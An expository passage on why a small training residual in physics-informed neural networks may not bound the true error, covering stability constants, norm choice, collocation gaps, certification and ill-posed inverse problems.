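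Lee fixes this by integrating the equation over the rod. The integral of u″ is u′(1) − u′(0), which is zero, so ε∫u = ∫f, which means the heat that leaks out equals the heat supplied. The average of u must therefore be ∫f/ε, which we can compute before training. Lee adds the squared difference between the candidate's average and this number to the loss. A shift by c now raises the loss by at least c². Since the equation already multiplies every other component by at least π², the squared error is at most the new loss, however small ε is.

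The constraint adds no information, because it follows from the equation and the end conditions. It only makes the loss more sensitive to one kind of error. Multiplying the whole loss by 1/ε² would instead raise the penalty for all errors by the same factor and leave the best candidate unchanged.

The constraint does not make the problem itself less sensitive to changes in f. If ε = 0.01, raising the heat supply f by 0.01 everywhere raises both the true temperature and the constraint's target by 1. Someone who knows the heat supply only to within 0.01 therefore knows the temperature only to within 1, however small either loss becomes. At ε = 0, the equation no longer determines the average temperature.

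### What trained networks got wrong

A theoretical worst case may not occur in practice, so Lee trained networks on four equations, each with and without an integral constraint. Each comparison used five pairs of networks, and both networks in a pair started from the same parameters.

One equation is the rod problem with ε(u + u³) in place of εu. Another is the Helmholtz equation −u″ − (4π² − ε)u = f with u = 0 at both ends, which describes a wave driven close to a resonance. Its left side multiplies sin(2πx) by ε and the other sine waves that satisfy the boundary conditions by at least 28 in magnitude, so the part of the error that the residual controls only weakly is a multiple of sin(2πx).

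In the steady Burgers equation, −εu″ + uu′ = 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, u goes from 1 at the left end to −1 at the right. For small ε, this change happens in a thin layer at the centre. If the layer is shifted by 0.25, the function still satisfies the equation, and its end values change by exponentially small amounts. After a tiny correction at the ends, the shifted function has an error of at least 0.5 but a loss of order e^(−1.5/ε). Lee constrains the integral of u to be zero, as it is for the true solution.

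The remaining equation describes a substance that spreads and multiplies at rate λ over a period T. Any error in its average amount grows exponentially. Lee's λ is ½. Suppose a candidate solution exceeds the true one by 0.001 × sinh(t/2), which is zero at the start. Its residual is 0.0005 at the start and shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ by t = 16, while its error grows to about 1.5. A small residual at the end of the period does not guarantee a small error there, because the equation amplifies earlier errors.

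| Equation and hardest setting | Weakly controlled error | Relative error, standard loss | Relative error, with constraint | Final losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear rod, ε = 0.001 | constant shift | 15% | 0.0002% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Helmholtz, ε = 0.001 | multiple of sin(2πx) | 53% | 0.001% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Burgers, ε = 0.01 | displaced layer | 8.5% | 0.0004% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
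| Spreading and growth, T = 16 | drifting average | 6.2% | 0.003% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The figures are averages over five runs. In the easiest settings, with ε = 1 or T = 4, both losses gave errors below 0.001 percent, and neither was much better.

The errors also had the predicted shapes. Lee plots solutions from one pair of runs for each setting. In these plots, the network's solution for the rod lies below the true solution by nearly the same amount everywhere, the Helmholtz solution is off by roughly a multiple of sin(2πx), and the Burgers solution has the layer slightly too far left. The evidence for the growth equation is less direct. The error rose with T as predicted, and penalising the drift of the average removed most of the error.

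A likely reason is that the loss is almost flat in the weakly controlled direction. Training quickly removes the errors that raise the loss, then makes little progress on the error that barely affects it. The standard deviation across runs was often nearly as large as the average error, so the remaining error depended heavily on the starting point.

The networks came much closer to the worst case on some equations than on others. For the Helmholtz equation with ε = 0.01, theory limits the squared error to 10,000 times the loss, and the largest ratio that Lee recorded during training was 9,280. For the Burgers equation, the sharp worst-case factor grows like εe^(2/ε), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁴ at ε = 0.01, but the largest recorded ratio at that ε was 3.4 million. Even a sharp stability constant may therefore be a very poor predictor of the ratio reached in training.

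Lee's analysis may also help explain why integral constraints had given mixed results in PINNs. They had already made PINNs work for a lithium-ion battery model, where predictions had been poor despite a small loss. In some other applications, they had not helped or had even reduced accuracy. According to Lee, a constraint should help if it measures a component that the loss controls weakly. Lee does not claim that this explains every reported gain, and the theory does not cover how a constraint affects training.

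### Matching the norm to the equation

The L² norm is a questionable measure of the residual even when no constant is large. For example, a candidate solution of −u″ = f on the unit interval, with u = 0 at both ends, might have error δ sin(kπx). Differentiating twice multiplies the size of the error by k²π², so the L² norm of the residual is k²π² times that of the error. This factor is about 10 for k = 1 and about 99,000 for k = 100.

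The energy norm of an error is the L² norm of its slope. It is the relevant size for anyone who needs heat flow or mechanical stress. Here are two candidates with equal errors in the energy norm:

| Error in the candidate | L² error | Energy-norm error | L² residual | Dual norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × sin(πx) | 0.0071 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| 0.0001 × sin(100πx) | 0.000071 | 0.022 | 7.0 | 0.022 |

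The rippled candidate's values are 100 times more accurate, but its L² residual is 100 times larger. The L² error here is at most 1/π² times the L² residual. No constant gives a bound in the other direction, because the ratio of residual to error grows without bound as the ripples get finer, so a very accurate candidate can have a very large L² residual. A candidate made of straight segments has no L² residual, because its second derivative is not an ordinary function at the kinks.

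The dual norm in the last column, also called the H⁻¹ norm, avoids this. It tests the residual against smooth functions instead of squaring it. A test function w is any function that is zero at both ends, and the dual norm of r is the largest value of ∫rw over all test functions whose slopes have L² norm 1. Let e = u − v be the error, so that −e″ = r. Integration by parts gives

∫rw = ∫e′w′.

The right-hand side is at most the norm of e′ times the norm of w′, with equality when w is a multiple of e. So the dual norm of the residual equals the energy norm of the error, with no stability constant to find.

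Dividing the coefficient of each sin(kπx) by kπ and then taking the L² norm gives the dual norm of a residual made of sine waves. Bastidas Olivares, Acosta Castrillón and Muñoz (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Industrial Processes*, train a network on a dual norm of this kind to model the freezing of coffee extract. The sine functions that they print as their test basis omit the division by kπ, although the theory requires test functions whose slopes have norm 1. With the printed functions, the calculation would give the ordinary L² norm of the residual's first few waves instead of the dual norm.

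Most equations do not give exact equality, but a similar argument works for many linear ones. Multiply the equation by a test function w and integrate by parts. The result has the form a(u, w) = ∫fw, where a combines u and w and their slopes. For the rod with the leak, it is ∫(u′w′ + εuw). Suppose there are positive numbers M and γ such that, for all e and w,

a(e, w) ≤ M ‖e‖ ‖w‖ and a(e, e) ≥ γ ‖e‖².

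The residual tested against w is a(e, w). The first condition limits it to M‖e‖‖w‖, and choosing w = e in the second shows that it can reach at least γ‖e‖². Hence

(1/M) × dual norm of residual ≤ ‖e‖ ≤ (1/γ) × dual norm of residual.

This is the two-sided bound for linear systems applied to functions, with M/γ in place of the condition number. This ratio can be large even for a simple equation. Bastidas Olivares and colleagues test their method on heat flow over one unit of time, split into 128 steps. At each step, the network must solve u − u″/128 = g on an interval of length π, where g is known from the step before. If the norm measures slopes, M is 129/128 and γ is 1/128, so the residual weights the smoothest errors up to 129 times as heavily as the roughest ones. The residual and the error are equivalent, as the paper says, but only up to a factor of 129. If the norm of a function w were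 the square root of a(w, w) instead, both constants would be 1.

Matching the norms this way gives a weakly controlled error less weight but does not reduce it. For the leaking rod, a constant error e = c gives √a(e, e) = √ε × c. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the error and the residual are both 0.1 in the matched norms, but the computed temperature is still off by 1.

### Error estimators in finite-element software

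Engineers relied on these bounds long before PINNs. The finite-element method divides an object into small pieces, called elements, and looks for a solution that is a simple polynomial on each. The software can then estimate the error in each element from its residual and split the elements where the estimate is largest.

The rod equation −u″ = f shows how this works. Suppose that the finite-element solution consists of straight segments, each of length h. For this equation, it happens to be exactly right at the points where segments meet. Within a segment, the error e is therefore zero at both ends, and it satisfies −e″ = f because a straight line has no second derivative. Multiplying by e and integrating gives ∫(e′)² = ∫fe, which is at most ‖f‖ ‖e‖. A function that vanishes at both ends of an interval of length h satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ (h/π) ‖e′‖. So, on each segment,

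‖e′‖ ≤ (h/π) ‖f‖.

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known. If f = 1 and the rod has ten segments, the estimate for the whole rod is 0.0318 and the true energy-norm error is 0.0289.

An estimator is reliable if the true error is at most a constant times the estimate, and efficient if the estimate is at most a constant times the true error. Reliability keeps a small estimate from hiding a large error. Without efficiency, the software might keep dividing elements whose error is already tiny. The estimate above is always reliable, with constant 1, but it is efficient only if f varies slowly. If f oscillates many times within one segment, the contributions to e largely cancel and the estimate can be far too high. Statements of efficiency therefore usually include an extra term for such oscillation. In two and three dimensions, estimators of this type also include the jumps in slope between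 neighbouring elements, and their constants depend on the shapes of the elements.

### High-dimensional control problems

For some nonlinear equations, the L² residual gives no bound on the error. In *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved this for a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Such equations come from optimal control, where the aim is to steer a system that also moves at random so that the expected total cost is as low as possible. The unknown u(x, t) is the lowest expected cost from state x at time t, and its slopes determine the best way to steer. The state consists of n numbers, such as an investor's holdings in n assets, so the equation has n dimensions plus time.

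Wang and colleagues compare L^p norms, where the L^p norm of r is the integral of |r|^p raised to the power 1/p. As p grows, the norm depends more on the peaks of r and approaches the maximum norm. The choice of p matters a great deal in high dimensions, where small regions have almost no volume. Suppose a residual equals 1,000 on a cube with sides of length 0.5 and zero elsewhere. In 100 dimensions, its L² norm is about 10⁻¹², its L⁵⁰ norm is 250, and its maximum is 1,000.

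They also prove a negative theorem for an equation of this type. For any p up to n/4, some candidate satisfies the final condition exactly and has an arbitrarily small L^p residual but an arbitrarily large error. The candidate differs from the true solution only within a bounded region. The error is large even in norms that average it, so it is not just a narrow spike. Since p = 2 is at most n/4 when n is at least 8, a small L² residual does not bound the error for this equation in eight or more dimensions.

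A matching positive theorem shows that the residual controls the error when p is large enough. For quadratic control costs in 100 dimensions, the theorem requires p of at least 50 for the equation and an exponent above 5,000 for the final condition. Wang and colleagues therefore use the maximum norm. They alternate between searching for points where the residual is largest and training the network at those points, a method borrowed from adversarial training of image classifiers.

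Their experiments used a control problem with a known solution. The standard L² loss gave average relative errors of 3.5 percent in 100 dimensions and 6.7 percent in 250. The adversarial method reduced them to 0.27 and 0.95 percent. When the error measure included slopes, the error in 100 dimensions fell from 11.3 to 2.2 percent. These figures reflect the networks and training methods of 2022 and are now of historical interest.

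By the theorem, the error can be arbitrarily large even when the L² residual is small, but these networks had errors of only a few percent. Although the experiments show a consistent advantage for the method that theory favours, they don't demonstrate the failure in the theorem.

Wang and colleagues' results also show the limits of using a stability estimate to choose a training loss. When they minimised the L⁴, L⁸ and L¹⁶ losses directly in 100 dimensions, the errors were 2.4, 54 and 113 percent. A norm with a better guarantee was much harder to train on. A stability estimate bounds the error of a candidate whose residual is already small, but it does not guarantee that training will find one.

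### First-order least squares

Qiu and colleagues keep the L² norm and change the equation instead. For the rod, they would introduce the slope σ = u′ as a second unknown and replace −u″ = f with two equations:

σ − u′ = 0
−σ′ = f

The network predicts both u and σ, and the loss is the sum of the squared L² residuals of the two equations. The loss contains no second derivatives, and it is an ordinary integral that can be computed without searching over test functions. The matching norm for the error includes the values and first derivatives of both u and σ.

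Splitting the errors into waves shows that, for the rod, the error in this norm is at most 1.23 times the square root of the loss, and the square root of the loss is at most 1.12 times the error. Fine ripples no longer distort the comparison. For example, if u is wrong by δ sin(kπx) and σ is exact, the residual is the slope of that error.

Mathematicians have long known two-sided bounds of this kind for many linear equations, and Qiu and colleagues extend them to nonlinear ones. For nonlinear equations, the bound may hold only near one solution, as x² = 4 shows. If a candidate x is 2 + e, then x² − 4 = 4e + e², whose size is at least (4 − |e|) × |e|. The 4 is the slope at the solution, and the |e| subtracted from it comes from the curvature. The bound is useful until |e| reaches 4, when the candidate can be −2, the other solution. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues has the same form. The linearised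 equation must be stable, with some constant c in place of the 4, and the candidate must be close enough to the solution that a positive constant remains after subtracting the effect of the change in the linearisation from c.

How close is close enough depends on the nonlinearity. Qiu and colleagues study three kinds:

- If the nonlinear term is κu³ with κ ≥ 0, the bound holds for all candidates up to any chosen size, although its constants depend on that size. The cubic term always pushes in the same direction as the error, so it cannot cancel the rest of the residual.
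- If the conductivity is proportional to 1 + u², the substitution U = u + u³/3 makes the equation linear. The bound again needs no closeness to the solution, but it does need a limit on the candidate's values and slopes.
- For a rubber-like solid under load, the linearised equation can lose its stability as the load grows. Qiu and colleagues prove the bound only in a neighbourhood of one solution, and only on the assumption that the linearised equation is stable there.

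They then measured how error and residual compare in practice. For each problem, a network predicted solutions for 500 test cases, such as different arrangements of conducting material, and a finite-element solution served as the reference. Because even the reference leaves some residual, they subtracted its loss from the network's loss and took the square root. The error divided by this number was:

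| Problem | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction, linear | 1.48 | 0.41–3.22 |
| Heat conduction with a cubic term | 1.31 | 0.54–2.98 |
| Flow with conductivity proportional to 1 + u² | 0.89 | 0.58–1.55 |
| Rubber-like solid under load | 0.86 | 0.43–1.21 |

Within each problem, the largest ratio is between about three and eight times the smallest. This range is narrow enough to use the residual to distinguish good predictions from bad ones, though the same threshold would correspond to different errors in different problems. Subtracting the reference solution's residual matters most for heat conduction, where that residual made up more than half of the network's average loss.

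The proven constants are more pessimistic than the observed ratios of error to residual. For the problem with the cubic term, the theory allows an error of about 29 times the residual. Calculating the stability constant numerically at the reference solutions for 50 of the test cases gave at most 9.7, and the largest observed ratio was 2.98. For the rubber-like solid, no proven constant is available, but Qiu and colleagues' numerical calculation showed no loss of stability at any of the 552 states they tried. Such a calculation may overestimate the stability of the true equation because it uses a finite mesh.

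They also compared their network with others that predict values on a grid, and the choice of norm reversed the ranking. For the rubber-like solid, the Fourier neural operator, a widely used grid-based network, had an L² error of 0.75 percent, against 2.6 percent for theirs. In the norm that includes derivatives, the Fourier neural operator had an error of 49 percent, against 2.4 percent for theirs. Better training would not have closed most of that gap, because even the reference solution's grid values, joined by straight-line interpolation, have an error of 44 percent in that norm.

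## Residuals checked at only some points

A stability constant limits the error only if the residual is small over the whole domain, but the usual PINN loss averages the residual over finitely many points, called collocation points. A check's coverage is the set of points, states or requirements it tests. Without further assumptions, a check gives no information outside its coverage. A software test suite has a gap in coverage when no test runs a faulty line, and so does a log of past actions that omits situations an AI system will later encounter.

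### Zero at every grid point

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The equation is f(x) = 0 for x between 0 and 1, so the residual and the error are the same function. The residual is checked at n + 1 evenly spaced grid points. The candidate solution is zero at each point, climbs to 1 within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, stays there, and drops back to zero just before the next point. It equals 1 on 98 percent of the interval for n = 10 and on 99.996 percent for n = 20. The measured residual is zero for every n, but the largest error stays at 1 and the average error approaches 1 as the grid gets denser.

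These functions can also make a wrong solution to a differential equation pass a check at the grid points. The equation y′ = 0 with y(0) = 0 has the solution y = 0. A candidate that starts at zero and has the n = 10 function above as its slope satisfies the equation exactly at all eleven grid points, yet it reaches 0.99 at x = 1.

Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) proved in *On the convergence of PINNs* that real networks can do something similar. Their result covers several common equations and tanh networks, the usual choice in PINNs, and it holds for any number of collocation points, wherever they lie. In one example, a wire with both ends held at temperature zero starts with a bell-shaped temperature profile, which should spread out and fade. The misleading network matches the starting profile and then drops to zero almost at once, before the earliest collocation point. As the drop gets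 faster, the training loss approaches zero, because zero temperature satisfies the heat equation, but the mean squared residual over the whole domain grows without limit. A drop of size 1 in a time w has a rate of 1/w, and integrating the square of that rate over the time w gives 1/w.

The theorem proves only that such networks exist, not that training finds them. They can change so abruptly only if their weights are enormous, but a low training loss alone cannot rule them out.

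### Limiting how steeply candidates can vary

The misleading functions have to change more and more abruptly between the points. For n = 10 the steepest slope is 1,024, and for n = 20 it is over a million. Mukherjee and colleagues rule this out by requiring the candidates to stay in a compact set. Roughly, a set of functions is compact if it contains its limits and if, for any tolerance, some finite list of functions includes a match within that tolerance for every member. The functions in the counterexample have no such list for small tolerances, because any two of them differ by about 1 somewhere.

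A shared bound on the slope and a bound on the value at one point give compactness. If no slope exceeds 10, a function's values on a fine grid determine it everywhere to within a small tolerance, and rounding those values leaves only finitely many possibilities. Mukherjee and colleagues rely on the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which uses this idea.

Now suppose that the candidates stay in a compact set and that their residuals at the checked points shrink to zero as those points become dense. By compactness, some subsequence of the candidates converges to a limit. The residual of that limit is continuous and must be zero everywhere. If the equation has only one solution, the limit is that solution. The same argument applies to any subsequence, so the entire sequence must converge to it.

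Using the theorem requires knowing in advance that the solution is unique, since otherwise the candidates could alternate between two solutions with zero residual. It also requires knowing that the cap is at least as high as the true solution's steepest slope, because with a lower cap the candidates cannot approach that solution. The limit on a network's steepness has to come from its weights, because measuring slopes at sample points would leave the same gaps as measuring residuals there.

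For a differential equation, limiting the candidate's slope is not enough. The misleading candidate for y′ = 0 never has a slope above 1, but its slope changes abruptly. The limit must therefore apply to how abruptly the derivatives in the equation can change. The theorem allows for this by requiring that close candidates have close residuals, which for y′ = 0 means using a norm that includes slopes. Mukherjee and colleagues derive suitable limits on first derivatives for one type of network. Their numerical evidence for compactness is weaker because it concerns only the candidate's slope. For a heat equation with three space dimensions, their limit on that slope fell from 5,357 to 198 as the networks grew from 800 to 6,400 units. The heat equation contains second derivatives, and a limit on the slope doesn't restrict how abruptly those can change.

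Doumèche and colleagues instead add a penalty for large weights, which limits all derivatives at once. They prove that, with enough points, the residual over the whole domain then approaches the lowest value that a network of the given size can reach. Under the theorem, the penalty can shrink as the number of points grows, but only very slowly. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a network with two hidden layers, the penalty's coefficient is the number of points raised to the power −1/116. With a million points, it is still 0.89. A much smaller penalty may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) notes that even minimizing the residual over the whole domain does not guarantee convergence to the solution, and adds a further penalty on derivatives.

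Random points also work if the sampling can reach every region and the candidates stay in one fixed compact set. For a function chosen beforehand, the average squared residual at random points approaches the true average as the number of points grows. But training fits a network to those same points, so the sample average must be accurate for every function on the finite list at once. The number of points needed grows slowly with the length of the list. If squared residuals never exceed 1, about 26,500 points are enough to estimate the average for one function to within 0.01 with 99 percent probability. For a list of 10¹⁰⁰ functions, the inequality that Mukherjee and colleagues use requires about 1.2 million.

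### Bounding the residual everywhere

The convergence theorems describe what happens as the number of points grows, but a user has a fixed number. Suppose that the residual's slope is at most L, and that no place in the domain is farther than δ from a checked point. Then

largest residual ≤ largest measured residual + Lδ.

The distance δ, called the fill distance, measures the size of the gaps in coverage. Multiplying the right-hand side by the stability constant gives a bound on the error. Keeping this bound small can require many points. If L is 1,000 and the gaps may add no more than 0.01, an interval of length 1 needs 50,000 points and a square with sides of length 1 needs 2.5 billion.

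Verification software instead bounds the residual over small pieces of the domain. One method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. The bounds are valid but often too wide. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Cutting the domain into smaller pieces narrows the intervals.

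Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, apply this to a small PINN for the rod equation −u″ = π² sin(πx), with u = 0 at both ends. They trained it at 50 points between 0.01 and 0.99, where the root-mean-square residual was about 0.019. They then divided the rod into 10,000 pieces and used interval arithmetic to prove that the residual is at most 0.077 everywhere. The residual was largest at the two ends, just outside the range of the training points. The stability constant for this equation is 1/8, so the error is at most 0.0096 plus the mismatch at the ends. The actual error was about 0.0009.

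Mukherjee and colleagues follow the same procedure for a range of equations, using two existing tools. dReal searches for a counterexample to a proposed inequality, and autoLiRPA encloses the network's output between linear functions on each piece of the domain. For problems in two variables, they used 10,000 pieces. In their Poisson test, for example, which has the form of a steady temperature problem on a unit square, the software took 45 minutes to certify a residual of at most 0.0321. Multiplying this by the stability constant, again 1/8, and adding the boundary error of 0.00002 gives an error bound of 0.00403.

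| Equation | Certified error bound | Reference error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 0.0169 | 0.00031 | 54 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 5 | 0.232 | 0.00122 | 190 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.00403 | 0.00180 | 2.2 |
| Heat, one dimension | 0.00345 | 0.00266 | 1.3 |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of two phases) | 0.0409 | 0.0219 | 1.9 |

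The Van der Pol bounds are loose because the proof has to assume that errors grow at the fastest possible rate throughout. With a growth rate of 5 over two units of time, this assumption alone contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Mukherjee and colleagues tighten the bounds by dividing the time interval and recalculating the rate on each part.

The ratios near 2 probably make the bounds look much better than they are. In the Poisson, heat and wave tests, the reference error is itself an upper limit, which autoLiRPA computed by comparing the network with the known solution. The actual errors may be far smaller. In the separate experiment on steepness, a network of the same width solved a three-dimensional heat equation with a largest error of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at the test points. The bounds and reference errors in the table may therefore be close mostly because both calculations are similarly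 loose.

Two of the derivations also contain mistakes. The proof for the wave equation loses a factor of √2 when it converts energy into error, and restoring it raises the bound by about 40 percent. The other mistake is in the derivation for an elastic solid, where a test gave a bound of 0.0155 and a reference error of 0.0106. The derivation requires a norm of the boundary mismatch that grows as ripples in the mismatch get finer, but it uses a multiple of the largest mismatch instead. No fixed multiple is large enough, because a ripple of any height can be fine enough to exceed it in that norm. The software's bound on the residual may still be correct, but it does not certify the solution if the theorem relating the residual to the error is wrong.

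*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the residual over the whole domain but compares it with the error only empirically. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) encloses the solution of an ordinary differential equation between a lower and an upper function. A function that starts above the solution stays above it if its slope is always greater than the slope the equation prescribes at the function's current value. Interval arithmetic can verify this slope condition at every moment.

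Sometimes an approximate solution is enough. Engineers prove that a system returns to rest by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path the system can take. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, shows that a one-sided bound on the residual guarantees that the network's approximation is a valid Lyapunov function, even if it differs from the exact solution.

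### A condition between two materials

In the heat-conduction problem of Qiu and colleagues, which has sixteen square inclusions, the residual check has a gap that adding points cannot close. A simpler example shows why. Suppose a rod has both ends at temperature zero, and a heater of negligible thickness at its midpoint supplies one unit of heat. The steady temperature rises linearly from one end to 1/4 at the heater, then falls linearly to the other end. It satisfies u″ = 0 on each half, but its slope must also drop by exactly 1 at the heater.

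A residual evaluated point by point on the two halves contains only u″. It is zero for the true solution, but also for u = 0, the temperature of a rod with no heater, and for a tent of any other height. Random sampling doesn't expose these wrong solutions, because a random point has probability zero of landing exactly on the heater. Interval arithmetic doesn't either, because it would correctly prove that the residual of u = 0 is zero on both halves. A cap on steepness doesn't rule out u = 0, which is flat. The compactness theorem doesn't apply, because the equation has many solutions without the condition at the heater.

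Training can even favour the wrong answer. A smooth network must round off the peak of the tent. If it does so over a width w, its second derivative there is about 1/w, so its residual is large at any collocation point near the peak, whereas the residual of u = 0 is zero there.

In the problem that Qiu and colleagues study, the missing condition is that the total flux, which combines the heat flow with the source field, must not jump across the edges of the inclusions. Both the conductivity and part of the heat source jump there. The first-order formulation from the previous section enforces this condition because its second unknown σ, here the total flux, is continuous. For the rod, the source field is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right, and the two equations are σ = u′ + field and σ′ = 0. If u = 0, σ would have to jump from 0 to 1 to satisfy the first equation. Since σ is continuous,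 the loss for u = 0 cannot fall below about 0.23, and this wrong solution no longer passes the check.

The software must still evaluate this residual accurately. Qiu and colleagues tested FC-PINO, a network that predicts temperature and flux on a grid and estimates the residual from the grid values. On the problem with inclusions, FC-PINO calculated an average loss of 0.026, while finite-element software calculated 2.0 for the same predictions. The relative error was 146 percent in the norm that includes derivatives. Much of this error comes from describing the flux by grid values, since even the exact values, joined by linear interpolation, have an error of about 540 percent in that norm. On a flow problem without inclusions, FC-PINO calculated its own loss as 0.018, slightly below the 0.021 that finite-element software calculated for Qiu and colleagues' network. FC-PINO's error was 9.6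 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for their network.

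## Inverse problems: when different answers fit the data equally well

The rod problem in the previous section had too many solutions until the known condition at the heater was added. In an inverse problem, the information needed to single out one solution is often unavailable. A forward problem goes from cause to effect, for example from a rod's temperature now to its temperature an hour later. An inverse problem goes from measured effects back to their cause. Scanners solve one when they turn X-ray or radio signals into an image of an organ, and so does software that sharpens a blurred photograph. The residual is the difference between the actual measurements and those that a candidate cause would have produced.

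Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution for all possible data, the solution is unique, and the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data changes the solution as little as we like. Inverse problems can violate all three conditions.

The second condition fails when there are too few measurements. If our only measurement is x + y = 2, the equation left over in the first section, then (1, 1) and (5, −3) both have zero residual. Their difference, (4, −4), sums to zero, so adding it to a solution doesn't change the measurement. The null space of a measurement is the set of all changes that leave it unaffected, here the multiples of (1, −1). Unlike the weakly controlled errors of earlier sections, which barely change the residual, errors in the null space don't change it at all, so no stability constant exists.

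The usual way to restore uniqueness is to pick the solution with the smallest norm (Clason, 2020, *Regularization of Inverse Problems*), which here is (1, 1). This choice is only a convention, and if the true solution is (5, −3), its error is 5.66 in the Euclidean norm.

### The heat equation run backwards

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) includes the example of recovering a rod's initial temperature from its temperature at a later time. Suppose the rod has length π, its ends stay at zero, and the units are such that the temperature satisfies ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x². An initial wave sin(kx) then keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor e^(−k²t). To run the equation backwards over one unit of time, we must multiply each measured wave by e^(k²), which also multiplies the measurement error.

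| Frequency k | What remains of a wave of height 1 | Error in the initial wave if the measurement is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,900 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 72 million |

No thermometer could detect a wave of height 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so an initial temperature with the fifth wave fits the data as well as one without it. The solution is still unique in theory, because e^(−k²) is never exactly zero. Hadamard's third condition fails because the ratio of error to residual grows without limit as k increases. The first condition also fails, because heat flow smooths out every jump. If measurement errors put a jump in the recorded temperature, no initial temperature could have produced that record.

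Clason calls such problems exponentially ill-posed and warns that we can generally expect only a very rough approximation. Others are much milder. When we differentiate a measured function, an error in the fifth wave grows by a factor of about 14, compared with 72 billion for the heat equation.

A computer works with finitely many numbers, so the problem it solves always has a finite stability constant. If a program represents only waves up to frequency N, the constant is e^(N²), which is about 8,100 for N = 3 and 72 billion for N = 5. Refining the grid therefore makes the problem less stable. Melnyk and Neumayer point out that using a coarse grid is already a form of regularization, which means replacing an unstable problem with a nearby stable one.

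### Why the data and the residual give no error bound

No formula can guarantee an error bound from the data and the residual alone. Suppose a formula gives a bound B. Real data always contain some error, however small. Whatever the value of B, we can add a wave of height 2B to the candidate, with a frequency high enough that its effect on the data is far below that error. The altered candidate could then be the true initial temperature, in which case the original one is wrong by 2B.

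A more modest aim is a method whose answers approach the truth as the measurement error shrinks to zero. In 1985, Bakushinskii published a theorem that determines when this is possible using the data alone. It applies to regularization methods, which replace the discontinuous inverse with a family of continuous approximations, indexed by a parameter that sets the amount of smoothing. For the heat equation, for example, we can keep only the first N waves, with N as the parameter. The rule for choosing the parameter may use the data, the noise level δ (an upper limit on the size of the measurement error), or both.

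A method converges if, for any exact data that have a solution, its largest error over all measurements within δ of those data goes to zero as δ does. The generalized inverse assigns to the data the smallest of the best-fitting solutions. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) states the theorem that a convergent method using only the data exists if and only if the generalized inverse is continuous. It is not continuous for the heat equation, so no such method exists for that problem.

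The heat equation illustrates Clason's short proof. Suppose the measured temperature is e^(−k²) sin(kx). This could be an exact measurement of a rod that started at sin(kx), or an inexact one of a rod that was at zero all along. A rule based only on the data must give the same answer in both cases. To converge, it must return sin(kx), because the measurement might be exact. But as k grows, the measured temperatures approach zero, so they are increasingly accurate measurements of the rod at zero, and the answers should approach zero too. Instead, every answer is a wave of height 1.

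If δ is known, a method can leave out the wave while it is below the noise level and recover it once δ is small enough. This makes convergence possible, but Clason proves that no single function of δ that shrinks to zero with δ can bound the error for all exact data up to a given size. If the rod started at sin(10x), for instance, the wave would be undetectable until δ fell below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

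The theorem, often called Bakushinskii's veto, concerns the worst case. Clason notes that a rule based on the data alone is sure to have trouble only if the noisy data could have been exact data for some other cause. Heat flow produces very smooth temperatures and real noise is usually irregular, so such rules often work in practice. Repeated measurements also help, because one can average them and estimate the noise level from them. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) shows that, with enough measurements, this achieves the best possible rate of convergence with high probability.

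### Assumptions that restore a bound

To get an error bound, we have to restrict the possible initial temperatures in advance. Limiting their slopes works, although the bound shrinks very slowly as the data become more accurate. Limiting only their size does not work, because sin(kx) has height 1 for every k. Let the size of a temperature be the Euclidean norm of its wave heights, and define the size of its slope in the same way. Suppose the candidate and the true initial temperature both have slopes of size at most 1 and match the data to within δ. The data then limit the slow waves in the error, and the slopes limit the fast ones. The error is at most 0.50 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and at most 0.36 for δ = 10⁻¹², so making the thermometer a million times more accurate lowers the bound by only about a quarter.

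Clason's main assumption, called a source condition, is much stronger. For the heat equation, it requires the initial temperature to be itself the result of heat flowing for a time ν, starting from some earlier temperature of size at most ρ. If the candidate satisfies the same condition, the error is at most

2 × δ^(ν/(ν+1)) × ρ^(1/(ν+1)).

With ν = 1 and ρ = 1, this is 2√δ, or 0.002 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Clason also proves that, under this assumption, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than this power of δ.

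The data can't confirm such an assumption. With ν = 1 and ρ = 1, the source condition limits the height of the fifth wave in the initial temperature to 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but the measurements would look the same if the height were 1. The justification has to come from other evidence, such as a record that nobody had heated the rod for some time before the start.

### When a smaller residual makes the answer worse

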